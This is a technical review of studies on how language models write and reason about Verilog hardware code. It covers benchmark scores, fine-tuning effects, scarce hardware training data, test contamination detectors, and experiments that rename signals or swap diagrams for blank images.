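Functional failures rose in all four cases. That is expected when more code compiles, because code that doesn't compile never reaches the simulator, and Liu and colleagues offer much the same explanation. The last column, the share of compiling designs that worked, better shows whether training improved the circuits themselves. In the small Qwen model, this share more than doubled, so fine-tuning did more than teach it to write code that compiles. In the other three cases the share hardly moved, which fits the team's account better. Some skill may still have improved in those cases, because the newly compiling attempts were probably at harder problems.

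The two K2-Think runs had about the same overall gain, but K2-Think, which had already been through general reinforcement learning, got worse on only two of the 156 problems. K2-Think-SFT, which hadn't, improved on 46 and got worse on 34. It failed all ten attempts at 13 problems it had usually solved before. A model with one general method for designing circuits shouldn't lose solved problems this way, so K2-Think-SFT seems more likely to have a collection of separate habits.

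#### Practice and success by type

State machines made up about 25% of the reinforcement learning examples, but the trained models passed only 58–61% of attempts at them. The models passed 89–91% of attempts at problems about wires and groups of bits, which made up about 5% of the examples. Liu and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning can't make up for knowledge the models lack.

Success rates after training mostly reflect how hard each type of problem was at the start, and the wiring problems were easy. The change in each score is more informative. K2-Think-SFT improved by 16.5 points on state machines, its largest gain on any type, and by 4.6 on wiring. K2-Think improved by 11.5 points on state machines and 2.0 on wiring. These gains suggest that practice did help.

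#### Had K2-Think read any Verilog?

The team says the K2-Think models were trained only on data without hardware code, so it treats the experiment as a test of whether skill in ordinary programming transfers to hardware. But the source it cites covers only fine-tuning, not the underlying model's pretraining. The pretraining data probably included Verilog, because K2-Think passed 67.1% of attempts before the hardware training began, and a model that had never seen Verilog could hardly do that. The experiment therefore can't show transfer from software alone, only how reinforcement learning changes a model that already knows some Verilog.

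#### Missing knowledge, or knowledge not used?

In *EstRTL*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the errors of GPT-4o and three DeepSeek and Qwen models on VerilogEval's second version. They judged that on average 49% of the errors were obvious ones that a human engineer would be very unlikely to make, and many involved only one to three lines. In one problem, the upper half of a signal had to be the inverse of b and the lower half the inverse of a. The model wrote `{~a, ~b}`, which swaps the halves because Verilog puts the first item in the upper half. In another, the reset was supposed to act only on the clock tick, but the model wrote `always @(posedge clk or negedge resetn)`, which makes it act immediately. That line is a common idiom for immediate resets, so the model may have retrieved a template, but it could also have simply misread the description.

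A short hint often led the model to correct its code. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't always apply it. Some of the hints nearly give the answer away, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion. For the two halves, the hint specified which inverted signal belongs in which three bits. A neutral request to check the answer would be a better test.

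Overall, the NVIDIA results show that extra training doesn't reliably improve circuits that already compile. They don't establish that pretraining sets a fixed limit.

### How much of the syntax error is formatting?

A model can also design the right circuit but fail because its code doesn't have the form the testbench expects. Wang and colleagues give an example from VerilogEval's second version in which GPT-4o wrote correct logic but named the module `TopLevel`. The testbench requires `TopModule`, a name the description hadn't mentioned. Pinckney and colleagues list compile failures for the same version, including answers with no module declaration and answers that use a clock missing from the interface. Neither error necessarily means that the model misunderstood the circuit.

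*Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (Chakravertty, Koshti and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such details can matter for three small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. At first, none of the code compiled. Giving the exact module name, the list of inputs and outputs, and the permitted dialect of Verilog raised the share that compiled to 20%. Automatic clean-up, which corrected names, connections and keywords, raised it to 60%. The share of designs that passed simulation rose from 0 to 30%. This was a small pilot, and the clean-up repaired some real language errors as well as formatting, so the figures don't show what share of NVIDIA's syntax errors had the same cause.

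The NVIDIA results may partly reflect a formatting problem. Gemini 3 Pro made syntax errors in 29.3% of its attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 8.4%, but their designs that compiled were about equally good. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B mostly made syntax errors on 97 problems, and its fine-tuned version, CodeV-R1-Distill-7B, mostly solved 67 of them. Either the fine-tuning taught the model a great deal of hardware design, or the model already had much of the ability but gave its answers in an unusable form. To find out which, researchers would need to break down the syntax errors by cause and rerun the test with the same clean-up step for every model.

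### Harder tests

Scores fall steeply on tests with larger designs and different tasks. *RTL-BenchLS* has more than 10,000 designs and includes three kinds of task besides writing code from a description. Wang and colleagues ran eight models on them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, and checked every answer by formal equivalence.

| Task | What the model has to do | Best score |
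|---|---|---|
| Round trip | Describe a circuit in English, then rebuild it from the description | 23.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Masked code | Describe one block of a design, then rewrite it after the tester removes it | 28.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Repository fix | Repair a real fault from a user's report | 12.0% (DeepSeek-V3.2) |

Results from the same round-trip test on VerilogEval's smaller designs suggest that the stronger models can both write and understand circuits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 80.1% of those problems when it wrote from the given descriptions and 62.2% on the round trip. If describing and writing each succeeded 80% of the time, the round trip would succeed 64% of the time, so there is little sign of a separate weakness in describing circuits. Llama 3.3, by contrast, fell from 53.2% to 12.2%, where the same calculation would give 28%. Sonnet's larger drop, from 62.2% to 23.1%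 on the round trip, came from moving to the new designs, which are several times longer on average.

The form of the description also matters. Sonnet 4.5 reached 52.1% when it described the circuit in Python instead of English. The English descriptions had a length limit and often left out essential details. For a circuit that computes checksums, GPT-4o wrote that "certain bits" change by XOR without listing them, and its reconstruction failed. Two other models named bits 0, 5 and 12 and succeeded. A low round-trip score therefore partly reflects a poor choice of which details to include.

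When the models described a circuit in Python, the circuit they rebuilt from that description was right more often than the Python itself. They must have filled in or corrected parts of their own descriptions, perhaps by recognising the kind of circuit and recalling how it usually works. That would help on a familiar design, but on an unusual one they could replace the real behaviour with the standard one.

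One of the masked designs, an 8-bit unit that can add or subtract, shows this happening. The missing line sets a flag when the result is too large to fit. The original line compares two carry bits, which works for both operations, and it was in the models' input when they described it. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large described the flag as coming from an XOR and restored the line. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 described it as "signed overflow" and then wrote the textbook formula for addition, which checks whether two numbers with the same sign give a result with the opposite sign. That formula fails for subtraction. For example, 100 − (−100) is 200, which doesn't fit in a signed 8-bit number, but the two inputs have different signs, so the formula reports no overflow. This is only a single example, but it is one of the clearest published cases of template retrieval in hardware code.

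The scores for masked code are harder to interpret because all eight models fell between 21.9% and 28.2%. With 420 designs, the sampling error on each score is about two points, so Llama's first place is weak evidence that it is better than the others. The 12% score on the repository task represents 13 of 108 faults repaired. A repair counted only if it was equivalent to the maintainer's, which could rule out some reasonable alternatives. In one case, the right fix changed a single "+2" to "+1", but GPT-4o changed every "+2" in the design.

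*ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 44 modules from programming competitions and open processor designs. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest pass@1 among single models, both at 30.7%. That score is an equally weighted average of three groups of modules. One group has only nine processor parts, so passing or failing a single part changes the average by almost four points. Formatting may have affected some scores too. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 1.1%, below the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B at 7.0%, yet it was among the better models at writing Python versions of the same modules.

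If the models' main problem were that they had read too little Verilog, they should do much better in Python, which is far more common in training data. Opus 4.5 did only slightly better in Python on self-contained modules, with 40% against 36.7%, and it got none right in Python on processor parts and modules built from other modules. On those tasks, it probably lacked an accurate model of the hardware's behaviour, although Yu and colleagues also required the Python to fit their testing system, which may have lowered its scores.

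Results are similar for older models on CVDP, NVIDIA's broader benchmark. In *RTL-BenchMT*, Wang and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 scored 21.3% and 39.0% in two of CVDP's code-writing categories, compared with 80.1% on VerilogEval. According to Pinckney and colleagues, CVDP's problems were screened for whether a senior engineer could solve them from the description alone and whether the tests checked the behaviour described. Engineers later confirmed flaws in 4 of 94 problems in one category and 5 of 77 in the other. Correcting them changed the scores of Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o by at most 1.3 points, so flawed problems can't explain why CVDP is so much harder.

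### When the system can run a simulator

Scores for agents that test and revise their designs belong in a separate column from those of models working alone.

| System | Help available | Test | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None, one attempt | VerilogEval, first version | 90.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Best of 300 attempts | VerilogEval, second version | 95.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with *EvolVE* | Search over 300 designs, guided by testbench scores | VerilogEval, second version | 98.1% |
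| VeriRefine | A testbench that it writes from the description | VerilogEval, second version | All but 3 of 156 |
| MAGE with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Several agents that sample, debug and choose | *ChipBench* | 37.4% |

VeriRefine's result comes from *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026). One of VeriRefine's three failures was on a problem whose testbench connects to outputs that the reference design doesn't have, so simulation stops before it tests anything. *Veri-Sure* (2026) reports the same defect. So few valid problems remain unsolved that VerilogEval can now hardly distinguish between the best systems.

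The kind of feedback matters more than the few points between these scores. *EvolVE*'s search uses a testbench that measures how close each design is to the right behaviour. It can keep a partly correct design, have the model change it and test again, so it may find `cnt == 9` without the model working out why `cnt >= 10` fails. VeriRefine has to derive its tests from the description, so its success is better evidence that the system has worked out what the circuit should do, although the simulator still traces how the design behaves.

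Simulator feedback doesn't make a weak model reason, however. Chakravertty and colleagues fed compiler errors and simulation mismatches back to their small models for up to five rounds. This reliably fixed syntax but did little to correct state machines. In one problem, a turnstile was supposed to unlock when someone inserted a coin and lock again when they pushed through, but the model's design stayed unlocked after the push. The tools identified the clock cycle at which the outputs first went wrong, yet the model kept producing the same kind of error.

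MAGE scores over 95% on VerilogEval but only 37.4% on *ChipBench*, so tools don't remove the difficulty of larger designs either. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models have little room to improve on VerilogEval but plenty on *ChipBench* and *RTL-BenchLS*, and a large gain there without tools would be evidence of progress. For an agent, testers would need to score the model's first design, and its predictions of what that design will do, before it sees any simulation results.

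## What hardware code were the models trained on, and have the tests leaked into it?

VerilogEval's answers have been public for years, so some models' scores may come partly from recalling them. Developers of the strongest models rarely disclose their training data, so researchers have to infer its contents from publicly available hardware code and the models' behaviour.

### How much hardware code is there?

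There is far less public hardware code than software. *StarCoder* (2023) describes an open code model and lists its training data by language, after the developers had removed near-duplicates and low-quality files:

| Language | Files | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.9 million | 60.4 GB |
| C | 8.5 million | 53.9 GB |
| VHDL | 58,208 | 0.94 GB |
| SystemVerilog | 46,270 | 0.39 GB |
| Verilog | 75 | 0.001 GB |

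The Verilog figure is almost certainly a sorting error. The dataset identified languages by file extension alone, and Verilog shares its usual extension, `.v`, with the proof language Coq. Thakur, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Automated Verilog RTL Code Generation*, collected about 50,000 Verilog files (300 MB) from GitHub. Even if those files were added to StarCoder's training data, it would have contained about 37 times as much Python as code in all three hardware languages combined. The training release of the newer Stack v3 holds 15.9 terabytes of code, about 20 times StarCoder's total, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Hardware code would still be a tiny share of that unless it had grown far faster than software.

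Chip companies keep their designs secret, which is one reason for the shortage. In *OpenRTLSet*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gathered 102,000 Verilog modules from GitHub repositories with permissive licences. They translated another 5,000 from VHDL and produced 24,000 more by compiling C and C++ programs into Verilog.

The public code is also skewed towards small designs, partly because of how researchers clean it. Thakur's team dropped every file of 20,000 characters or more. *Towards the Imagenets of ML4EDA* (2023) reports that the same collection had about 65,000 files and 1 GB of text before that step, so the filter removed roughly a quarter of the files but 70% of the text. The team then added text from 70 Verilog textbooks, which brought the total to 400 MB.

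*VerilogDB* (Calzada, Ibnat and colleagues, 2025) started with about 30 GB from GitHub, plus small amounts from university courses and OpenCores, an archive of free hardware designs. Dropping testbenches and other unsuitable files left 2 GB and about 72,600 modules. About 12% of those were exact copies of others. By volume, 37% of the remainder failed a syntax check, and a synthesis tool couldn't turn 31% of what was left into gates. The final collection has 20,392 modules. The median module has four ports and 28 lines, but a few huge files pull the mean length up to 700 lines. A language model classed 46% of the modules as basic building blocks.

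Some larger training sets contain code that a language model wrote. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation*, reviewed 34 sets for tuning models on Verilog, which range from about 1,000 to a million examples. RTLCoder, one of the best known, has 27,000 examples, each pairing a request with a design. GPT-3.5 wrote them from a pool of 350 hardware keywords. Sets like this add many examples but probably few new kinds of circuit.

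### Why guessing pays

Hardware code is also repetitive. In *On the Naturalness of Hardware Descriptions*, Lee, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained simple models on the 100 most popular GitHub repositories in each of VHDL, Verilog and SystemVerilog. The models predict each token from the few before it. They were scored by cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower cross-entropy means more predictable text. VHDL was more predictable than Java, and Verilog and SystemVerilog were also highly regular. Duplicate files made up 15.5% of the VHDL, 6.5% of the SystemVerilog and 4.8% of the Verilog, against about 3% of the Java. Calzada's team probably found more duplicates in Verilog because it searched well beyond the popular repositories.

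Much of the repetition is within a single file. These VHDL lines come from a project that recreates the Commodore 64 home computer:

```vhdl
uart_rts    <= cia2_pbo(1);
uart_dtr    <= cia2_pbo(2);
uart_ri_out <= cia2_pbo(3);
```

A reader who doesn't know what the signals do can correctly guess that the next line will end in `cia2_pbo(4)`. Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to fill in the right-hand side of such assignments from the nearby lines and the types of the signals, and it was right 48% of the time. The network was small by today's standards, and its task didn't require it to work out what a circuit did.

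Cleaning can make the code even more uniform. According to Yang and colleagues, some teams rename signals to conventional names such as `clk` and `rst_n` and standardise the indentation. A model trained on such data may rely even more on signal names, which could affect its results when an experimenter changes them.

The training objective explains why regularity rewards guessing. Suppose that 95% of modules with a certain opening continue with `q + 1` and 5% with something else. A model that knows only these frequencies has an average loss of

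−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.

A model that always worked out the right continuation would have zero loss at that point in the text, a gain of only 0.29 bits. If the two continuations were equally common, the gain would be a full bit. A small corpus adds a second problem, because 400 modules of this kind would include only 20 exceptions. But models also learn from other material and can pick up step-by-step tracing from Python or mathematics, so a shortage of Verilog doesn't rule out circuit reasoning.

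Thakur's team published an error that fits the guessing account. They asked a CodeGen model that they had tuned on Verilog for a counter that goes from 1 to 12. One answer correctly reset the counter to 1 but then added 1 at every tick and never wrapped round, so the counter would go on to 13. Apart from the reset value, this is an ordinary counter. Another answer was correct.

### Why honest answers look copied

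Small modules leave little room for variety. A test has to fix the names of the inputs and outputs so that the testbench can connect to them. If the task is to choose between a and b, most engineers will write `assign y = sel ? b : a;` or one of a few alternatives. A flip-flop is almost always `always @(posedge clk) q <= d;`. Two engineers could easily write the same line independently, so a match of that length is weaker evidence of copying in hardware code than in novels.

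The tests and the training data also draw on the same teaching material. Thakur's team based its 17 test problems on classroom exercises and on HDLBits, the website behind VerilogEval, and trained its models partly on textbooks. Anyone who posts solutions to such exercises on GitHub adds test answers to the public code available for training. Answers can also leak through training data written by another model. If GPT-3.5 had memorised a test problem, it could have included the solution in the examples it wrote for RTLCoder.

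Yang and colleagues report that some teams try to filter test answers out of their training data. The VeriLogos team removed any example whose wording overlapped too much with VerilogEval or RTLLM, and the ScaleRTL team looked for shared runs of five tokens. These filters catch copies but can miss rewritten solutions, and they may also remove modules that people wrote independently. Test designers can instead use only recent code, as *RTL-Repo* (2024) did with repositories created after 15 October 2023.

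### Two ways to detect a leak

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) describe *VeriContaminated* as the first study of contamination in Verilog tests. They first searched two public training sets, RTLCoder and VeriGen (built by Thakur's team), for the design most similar to each reference solution in VerilogEval and RTLLM. They used the plagiarism detector Dolos, which compares syntax trees. These trees record the grammatical structure of code and ignore its spacing.

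Both training sets contained close matches to the tests, and RTLCoder's were closer. The team sees this as a sign of severe contamination. But any two AND gates have much the same syntax tree, so some close matches would appear even if no tests had leaked. To measure how many, researchers could run the same search with test problems written after the training sets were finished.

The team couldn't search the training data of most models, so it applied two detectors to the behaviour of twelve of them. It sampled 50 answers per problem from each model.

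CDD, the first detector, measures how much a model repeats itself. The idea is that a model reciting a memorised solution will give nearly the same text every time, while a model composing an answer will vary. The steps are:

1. Sample many answers to the same problem.
2. Count the edits (tokens inserted, deleted or replaced) that separate each one from a reference answer by the same model.
3. Count how many answers fall within a small distance, here 5% of the length. For a 60-token answer, that allows three edits.
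4. Flag the problem if enough of the answers are that close.

Min-K% Prob, the second detector, is based on surprise. A text that a model has never seen will usually contain a few tokens that the model thought unlikely, such as an odd signal name. A text it has memorised should contain none. The detector takes the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, a set E, and averages their logarithms:

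score = (1/|E|) Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens), summed over the tokens in E.

The team used thresholds between 0 and 1, so it presumably converted the average back into a probability. It set K to 20, so only the two least likely tokens in a ten-token line would count. If they had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the score would be about 0.65, which is above the main threshold of 0.55, and the detector would flag the line. If one of them had a probability of 0.01 instead, the score would fall far below the threshold.

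These are the results for seven of the twelve models, in percent:

| Model | RTLLM: CDD flags | RTLLM: Min-K% flags | RTLLM: passed | VerilogEval: CDD flags | VerilogEval: Min-K% flags | VerilogEval: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 98 | 44 | 100 | 99 | 60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 100 | 32 | 99 | 97 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 58 | 8 | 42 | 27 | 10 | 20 |
| CodeQwen 1.5 | 78 | 10 | 26 | 26 | 4 | 18 |
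| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 22 | 84 | 20 | 33 | 53 | 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 24 | 84 | 0 | 18 | 68 | 4 |
| GPT-2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

### Does contamination explain the scores?

Wang, Shao and colleagues argue that the two GPT models write Verilog better than the others because of contamination of nearly 100%. Across all twelve models, the CDD rate on RTLLM rises with the pass rate, with a correlation of about 0.8. But capability could also raise the CDD rate, because a capable model is more likely to repeat one good answer, while GPT-2 fails differently each time.

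The individual results fit the team's explanation poorly. CDD flagged all 156 VerilogEval problems for GPT-4o, including the 62 that the model failed. GPT-3.5 had nearly the same flag rates but a much lower score. Min-K% flagged 84% of RTLLM for LLaMA 2, which passed none of it. DeepSeek-Coder passed 42% of RTLLM, almost as much as GPT-4o, although Min-K% flagged only 8% of the problems.

The detectors also give conflicting results. On RTLLM, CDD flagged far more problems than Min-K% for DeepSeek-Coder and CodeQwen, but far fewer for LLaMA 2. The team acknowledges the disagreement and calls Min-K% unreliable for fine-grained comparisons.

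The GPT-3.5 results are another reason for doubt. Both detectors flagged every problem, but the model almost certainly hadn't seen the test. OpenAI says GPT-3.5's training data ends in September 2021, about two years before RTLLM first appeared. Every RTLLM rate in the study is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that the team used the even later 50-design version from 2024. GPT-3.5 had surely seen adders and counters like RTLLM's, though. At least for this model, the detectors seem to respond to familiar or easily predicted code, whether or not the test has leaked.

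#### Whose text did Min-K% score?

Min-K% is meant to measure how much probability a model assigns to a text it didn't generate, such as a test's reference solution. This requires the model's probabilities for every token of that text. Anyone can compute these for an open model, but the developers of closed chat models generally provide probabilities only for tokens the model generates. Wang, Shao and colleagues don't explain how they obtained probabilities for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but they write that detailed prompts may lead models to generate tokens with higher probabilities, which suggests that they scored the models' own answers.

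If so, the detector was measuring the model's confidence. A model mostly picks tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own answers will tend to score well whatever was in its training data. Since a model can be confident and wrong, this would explain both LLaMA 2's results and GPT-4o's high detector scores on problems it failed.

#### Larger models repeat themselves more

The team also ran CDD on three sizes of LLaMA 3.1. At the strictest setting, which counts only identical answers, it flagged nearly 100% of problems for the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models but only about 20% for the 8-billion one. The team suggests that larger models cover more training data. But Meta trained all three on much the same data, so the difference must come from what each model learned from it. Larger models memorise more, but they are also better at Verilog and more confident in their answers,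 and CDD can't separate these causes.

### Contaminating a model on purpose

To see what contamination does, the team fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA 3.1 8B on RTLCoder and another on VeriGen. It chose the training settings that produced the highest contamination rate, then compared the tuned models' answers with the original model's.

One comparison used a four-bit shift register from VerilogEval, which takes in one bit per tick and passes it out at the other end. The tuned model matched the reference. It wrote `{shift_reg[2:0], in}`, which moves every bit up one place and puts the new bit at the bottom, and took the output from the top bit, `shift_reg[3]`. The original model wrote `{in, shift_reg[3:1]}`, which moves the bits down, and made the output four bits wide instead of one. The team treats the reversed direction as a sign that the original model hadn't learned the usual pattern. But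 shifting down also works if the output comes from the bottom bit, so the original model's mistake was its output. The tuned model's expression is a common idiom that it could have learned from many designs other than the test's.

The other comparison used RTLLM's 8-bit adder. The tuned model built it from eight one-bit adders, each passing its carry to the next, as the reference does. The original model wrote the logic directly and failed to pass the carries along. For the top bit, it combined `a[7]` and `b[7]` with the carry into the whole adder instead of the carry from the seven bits below. For 127 + 1, the top bit should be 1, but this formula gives 0.

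The team describes the tuned model's adder as memorised, but the problem description asks for a series of one-bit adders, so following the instructions leads to the same structure. The code also differs from the reference, which defines the one-bit adder as `{cout, sum} = a + b + cin`, while the tuned model wrote out equivalent logic with XOR, AND and OR gates. The model may have recalled a textbook version, or it may have put the circuit together from parts it knew.

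The larger difficulty in both cases is that an improvement could come from learning ordinary Verilog or from leaked answers. The team trained the model on Verilog collections that resemble the tests, not on the tests themselves, and such training teaches ordinary Verilog along with any leaked answers.

The same ambiguity affects TED, the remedy the team tried. TED discards the answers that a model repeats most closely, because those are the most likely to be memorised. Pass rates fell as TED discarded more, which the team takes as a sign that it was removing memorised solutions. But a model also tends to repeat the answers it is most confident in, which are often correct. Discarding them would lower the score even of a model that had memorised nothing.

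### What a leak does to a score

Leaked answers raise scores, and they raise weak models' scores the most. Suppose a model can solve a share p of the problems unaided, a share c of the problems has leaked, and the model recalls a leaked answer with probability r. If recall is independent of skill, then

score = p + c·r·(1 − p).

If half of the problems leaked and models recall the solutions to 40% of those, a model that would otherwise score 50% scores 60%, and one that would otherwise score 90% scores 92%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 32. Leakage has probably inflated newer models' VerilogEval scores to some extent, because the solutions had been public for years before those models were trained. Models score lower on *ChipBench* and *RTL-BenchLS*, as they would if VerilogEval had leaked, but the larger designs in those tests could also explain the drop.

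VerilogEval's six unsolved problems offer a rough check on word-for-word recall. A reference design should always pass its own testbench, even if the problem description is faulty, so the 17 models in NVIDIA's study apparently weren't reciting the reference designs for those problems. They could still have been recalling solutions students had posted, which might lack the starting value the testbench seems to require.

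A cleaner experiment would add a random half of a new test's answers to a model's training data and keep the other half out. The difference between the model's scores on the two halves would measure the effect of the leak. Running CDD and Min-K% on both halves would show how often these methods raise false alarms.

Even this experiment wouldn't show how the model reached any one answer. A model may still work out a problem whose solution it has seen, and it can solve a problem that has never leaked by retrieving a template, such as when it is asked for a counter that runs from 3 to 11.

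## Do answers survive when the names change but the circuit does not?

Experimenters can't remove leaked answers from a trained model, but they can change how a test problem looks. A meaning-preserving rewrite changes a design's text but not its behaviour, so a model that reasons about the circuit should give the same answers for both versions. If its answers differ, the change in the text must be the cause.

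Here is a half adder, which adds two one-bit numbers, followed by the same circuit with neutral names:

```verilog
module half_adder (input a, input b,
                   output sum, output cout);
  assign sum  = a ^ b;
  assign cout = a & b;
endmodule

module m1 (input val_0, input val_1,
           output val_2, output val_3);
  assign val_2 = val_0 ^ val_1;
  assign val_3 = val_0 & val_1;
endmodule
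```

The symbol `^` means XOR. When both inputs are 1, both modules output 0 and 1, which is binary for two.

Besides renaming, the experimenter could swap the two `assign` lines, write `b & a` for `a & b`, add unnecessary brackets, or replace `a & b` with `~(~a | ~b)`. Equivalence checking can confirm that the rewritten circuit still behaves the same. When renaming, the experimenter has to change every use of a name, avoid clashes with existing names, and translate the names in the model's answer back before scoring it.

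An answer can change for reasons other than pattern matching. Even with greedy decoding, which removes the randomness of sampling by always picking the most probable token, a tiny edit can change the output when two tokens are almost equally probable. Some rewrites also make a circuit harder to read by any method, such as replacing `a & b` with `~(~a | ~b)`. The question also has to be about the circuit's behaviour, because a module's purpose depends partly on what its designer intended, and the names are evidence of that.

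### Writing circuits from a blank picture

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Mirage to Grounding*, gave eight models a circuit diagram and asked for the matching Verilog. The models also received the module's header (its name, inputs and outputs) but no English description. The 167 problems came from VerilogEval, RTLLM and two other public tests. About half were simple combinational circuits and a fifth were state machines.

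The team varied both sources of information. The picture was either the real diagram or a blank image, and the names were either the originals or placeholders such as `val_0`, which replaced the originals in the header and the diagram alike. These are the percentages of problems that five of the models solved in one attempt:

| Model | Original names, diagram | Original names, blank image | Neutral names, diagram | Neutral names, blank image |
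|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7 | 63.5 | 11.4 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 | 47.9 | 24.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 39.5 | 39.5 | 16.2 | 8.4 |
| MiMo-v2-omni | 37.7 | 41.3 | 19.2 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.0 | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.6 |

With the original names, all eight models did at least as well with a blank image as with the diagram. For GPT-5.4 the difference was only four problems, which could easily be chance. Opus 4.6 solved 34 problems only with the blank image and 16 only with the diagram, so the diagram probably did lower its score.

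On one problem, a half adder, Opus 4.6 wrote the same correct code whether it received the diagram or a blank image. The module's name, `TopModule`, didn't identify the circuit, but its outputs were called `sum` and `cout`, the usual abbreviation for "carry out". A circuit with two one-bit inputs and those two outputs is almost certainly a half adder. Without those names, each output could be any of the 16 functions of two bits, so 256 circuits would fit the same header.

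Another case is harder to explain by descriptive names. Opus 4.6 failed to write a three-state machine called `fsm_3state` when given the diagram, but succeeded when given a blank image. The name gives the number of states but not the transitions between them. If such a machine has a single one-bit input, it has six transitions, each of which can lead to any of three states, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible transition tables. Unless the rest of the header revealed much more, a model that writes the right table without the diagram has probably seen that machine before. All the problems came from public tests, so a familiar header may have prompted the model to recall a solution as well as describing the circuit. Repeating the experiment with newly written problems would show how much each contributes.

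#### What the blank pictures prove

Opus 4.6 solved 106 of the 167 problems from the header alone. The names alone are often enough, so a high score on this kind of test doesn't show that a model has read the diagram.

GPT-5.4 could use the diagram when it had little other information. With neutral names, it solved 41 problems with the diagram and 11 without it. Under the same conditions, the diagram helped six of the eight models and made no difference to one. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with it, but the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues estimate that models rely on the diagram in only 8–9% of problems, but that figure is an average over eight models, some of which could barely do the task. With neutral names, GPT-5.4 solved 18.6% of the problems only when it had the diagram.

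The low scores with neutral names are weak evidence about circuit reasoning, because reading an image is a separate skill. A model that can reason about gates may still misread which wire goes where. A model could also copy a diagram into Verilog gate by gate without working out what the circuit computes. Giving the models the same connections as text, with neutral names, would remove image reading from the comparison.

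A few problems remained solvable without names or a picture, because the header still shows the number and width of the ports. For example, a module with one input and one output is quite likely to be a wire or an inverter.

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 wrote the reference solutions. The team kept only those that passed the original testbenches and drew the diagrams from them, so each problem is one that at least one of these two models had already solved in some form. This probably raises their scores relative to the other models', but it can't explain why their scores fall when the names change, because the problems are the same in all four columns.

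#### Training a model to use the diagram

The team then trained its own small model, VeriGround, starting from the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. To make the training data, the team took Verilog designs from GitHub, drew a diagram of each, and made a second set of examples with placeholder names. Each set has about 27,000 examples. In the second set, the header reveals very little, so the model has to use the diagram to predict the code.

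| Training | Solved with original names | Solved with neutral names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| Original names only | 28.7% | 12.0% |
| Original and neutral names | 43.7% | 40.7% |
| The same, plus practice in when to refuse | 46.1% | 42.5% |

Adding the neutral examples cut the gap between the two columns from almost 17 points to 3. The mixed set is also about twice as large, which may explain part of the rise in the first column. But more ordinary examples alone would be unlikely to have closed the gap.

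Even after the mixed training, the model usually wrote code when the image was blank. The last stage of training taught it to refuse. The team showed it pairs of responses and rewarded the better one, which was the code when the diagram matched the header and a refusal when the diagram was blank or belonged to another circuit. The team gave the first eight tokens double weight because the first few words of a response determine whether it will be code or a refusal. After this stage, VeriGround refused at least 92% of blank images and wrongly refused at most 1.2% of real diagrams.

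With neutral names, VeriGround solved 56 problems that Opus 4.6 failed, and Opus 4.6 solved only four that VeriGround failed. VeriGround, the smaller model, was trained on diagrams drawn by the same program as the test's, and the large models had probably been trained on few of those, so its lead doesn't make it a better circuit designer. The result still shows that training can reduce reliance on names.

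### Assertions about rewritten code

A study of assertions avoids the problem of reading images, because the models get the circuit as text. Aditi (2026), in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, used 40 short programs made of nested `if` statements, such as this one:

```verilog
if (a)      x = y;
else if (b) x = z;
```

For each assignment, the model had to write an assertion giving the exact condition under which it happens. Here x takes the value of z only when a is 0 and b is 1, so the condition is `!a && b`. A model that writes only `b` has overlooked the earlier branch. The 40 programs contain 295 such behaviours. A script compared each condition with the correct one for every combination of true and false, so equivalent conditions counted as correct even if they were written differently.

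Aditi then rewrote the programs in three ways: reversing the order of conditions joined by "and" or "or", replacing all names with neutral ones such as `id_000`, and adding unnecessary brackets. The two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, are small open models from 2024, and both used greedy decoding.

Comparing the overall accuracy before and after a rewrite can hide changes that cancel out. Of the answers that were right on the original code, let B be the total number, R the number that stayed right after the rewrite and L the number that became wrong, so that B = R + L. Aditi defines

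conditional robustness = R / B,

invariance failure = L / B = 1 − R / B.

A model whose answers depended only on the circuit would have an invariance failure of zero. These are the results:

| Model | Rewrite | Right before | Right after | Invariance failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Order of conditions | 70.0% | 67.1% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Neutral names | 69.8% | 68.8% | 10.2% |
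| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Extra brackets | 69.8% | 58.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Order of conditions | 53.2% | 58.2% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Neutral names | 53.9% | 63.7% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Extra brackets | 53.9% | 49.8% | 27.0% |

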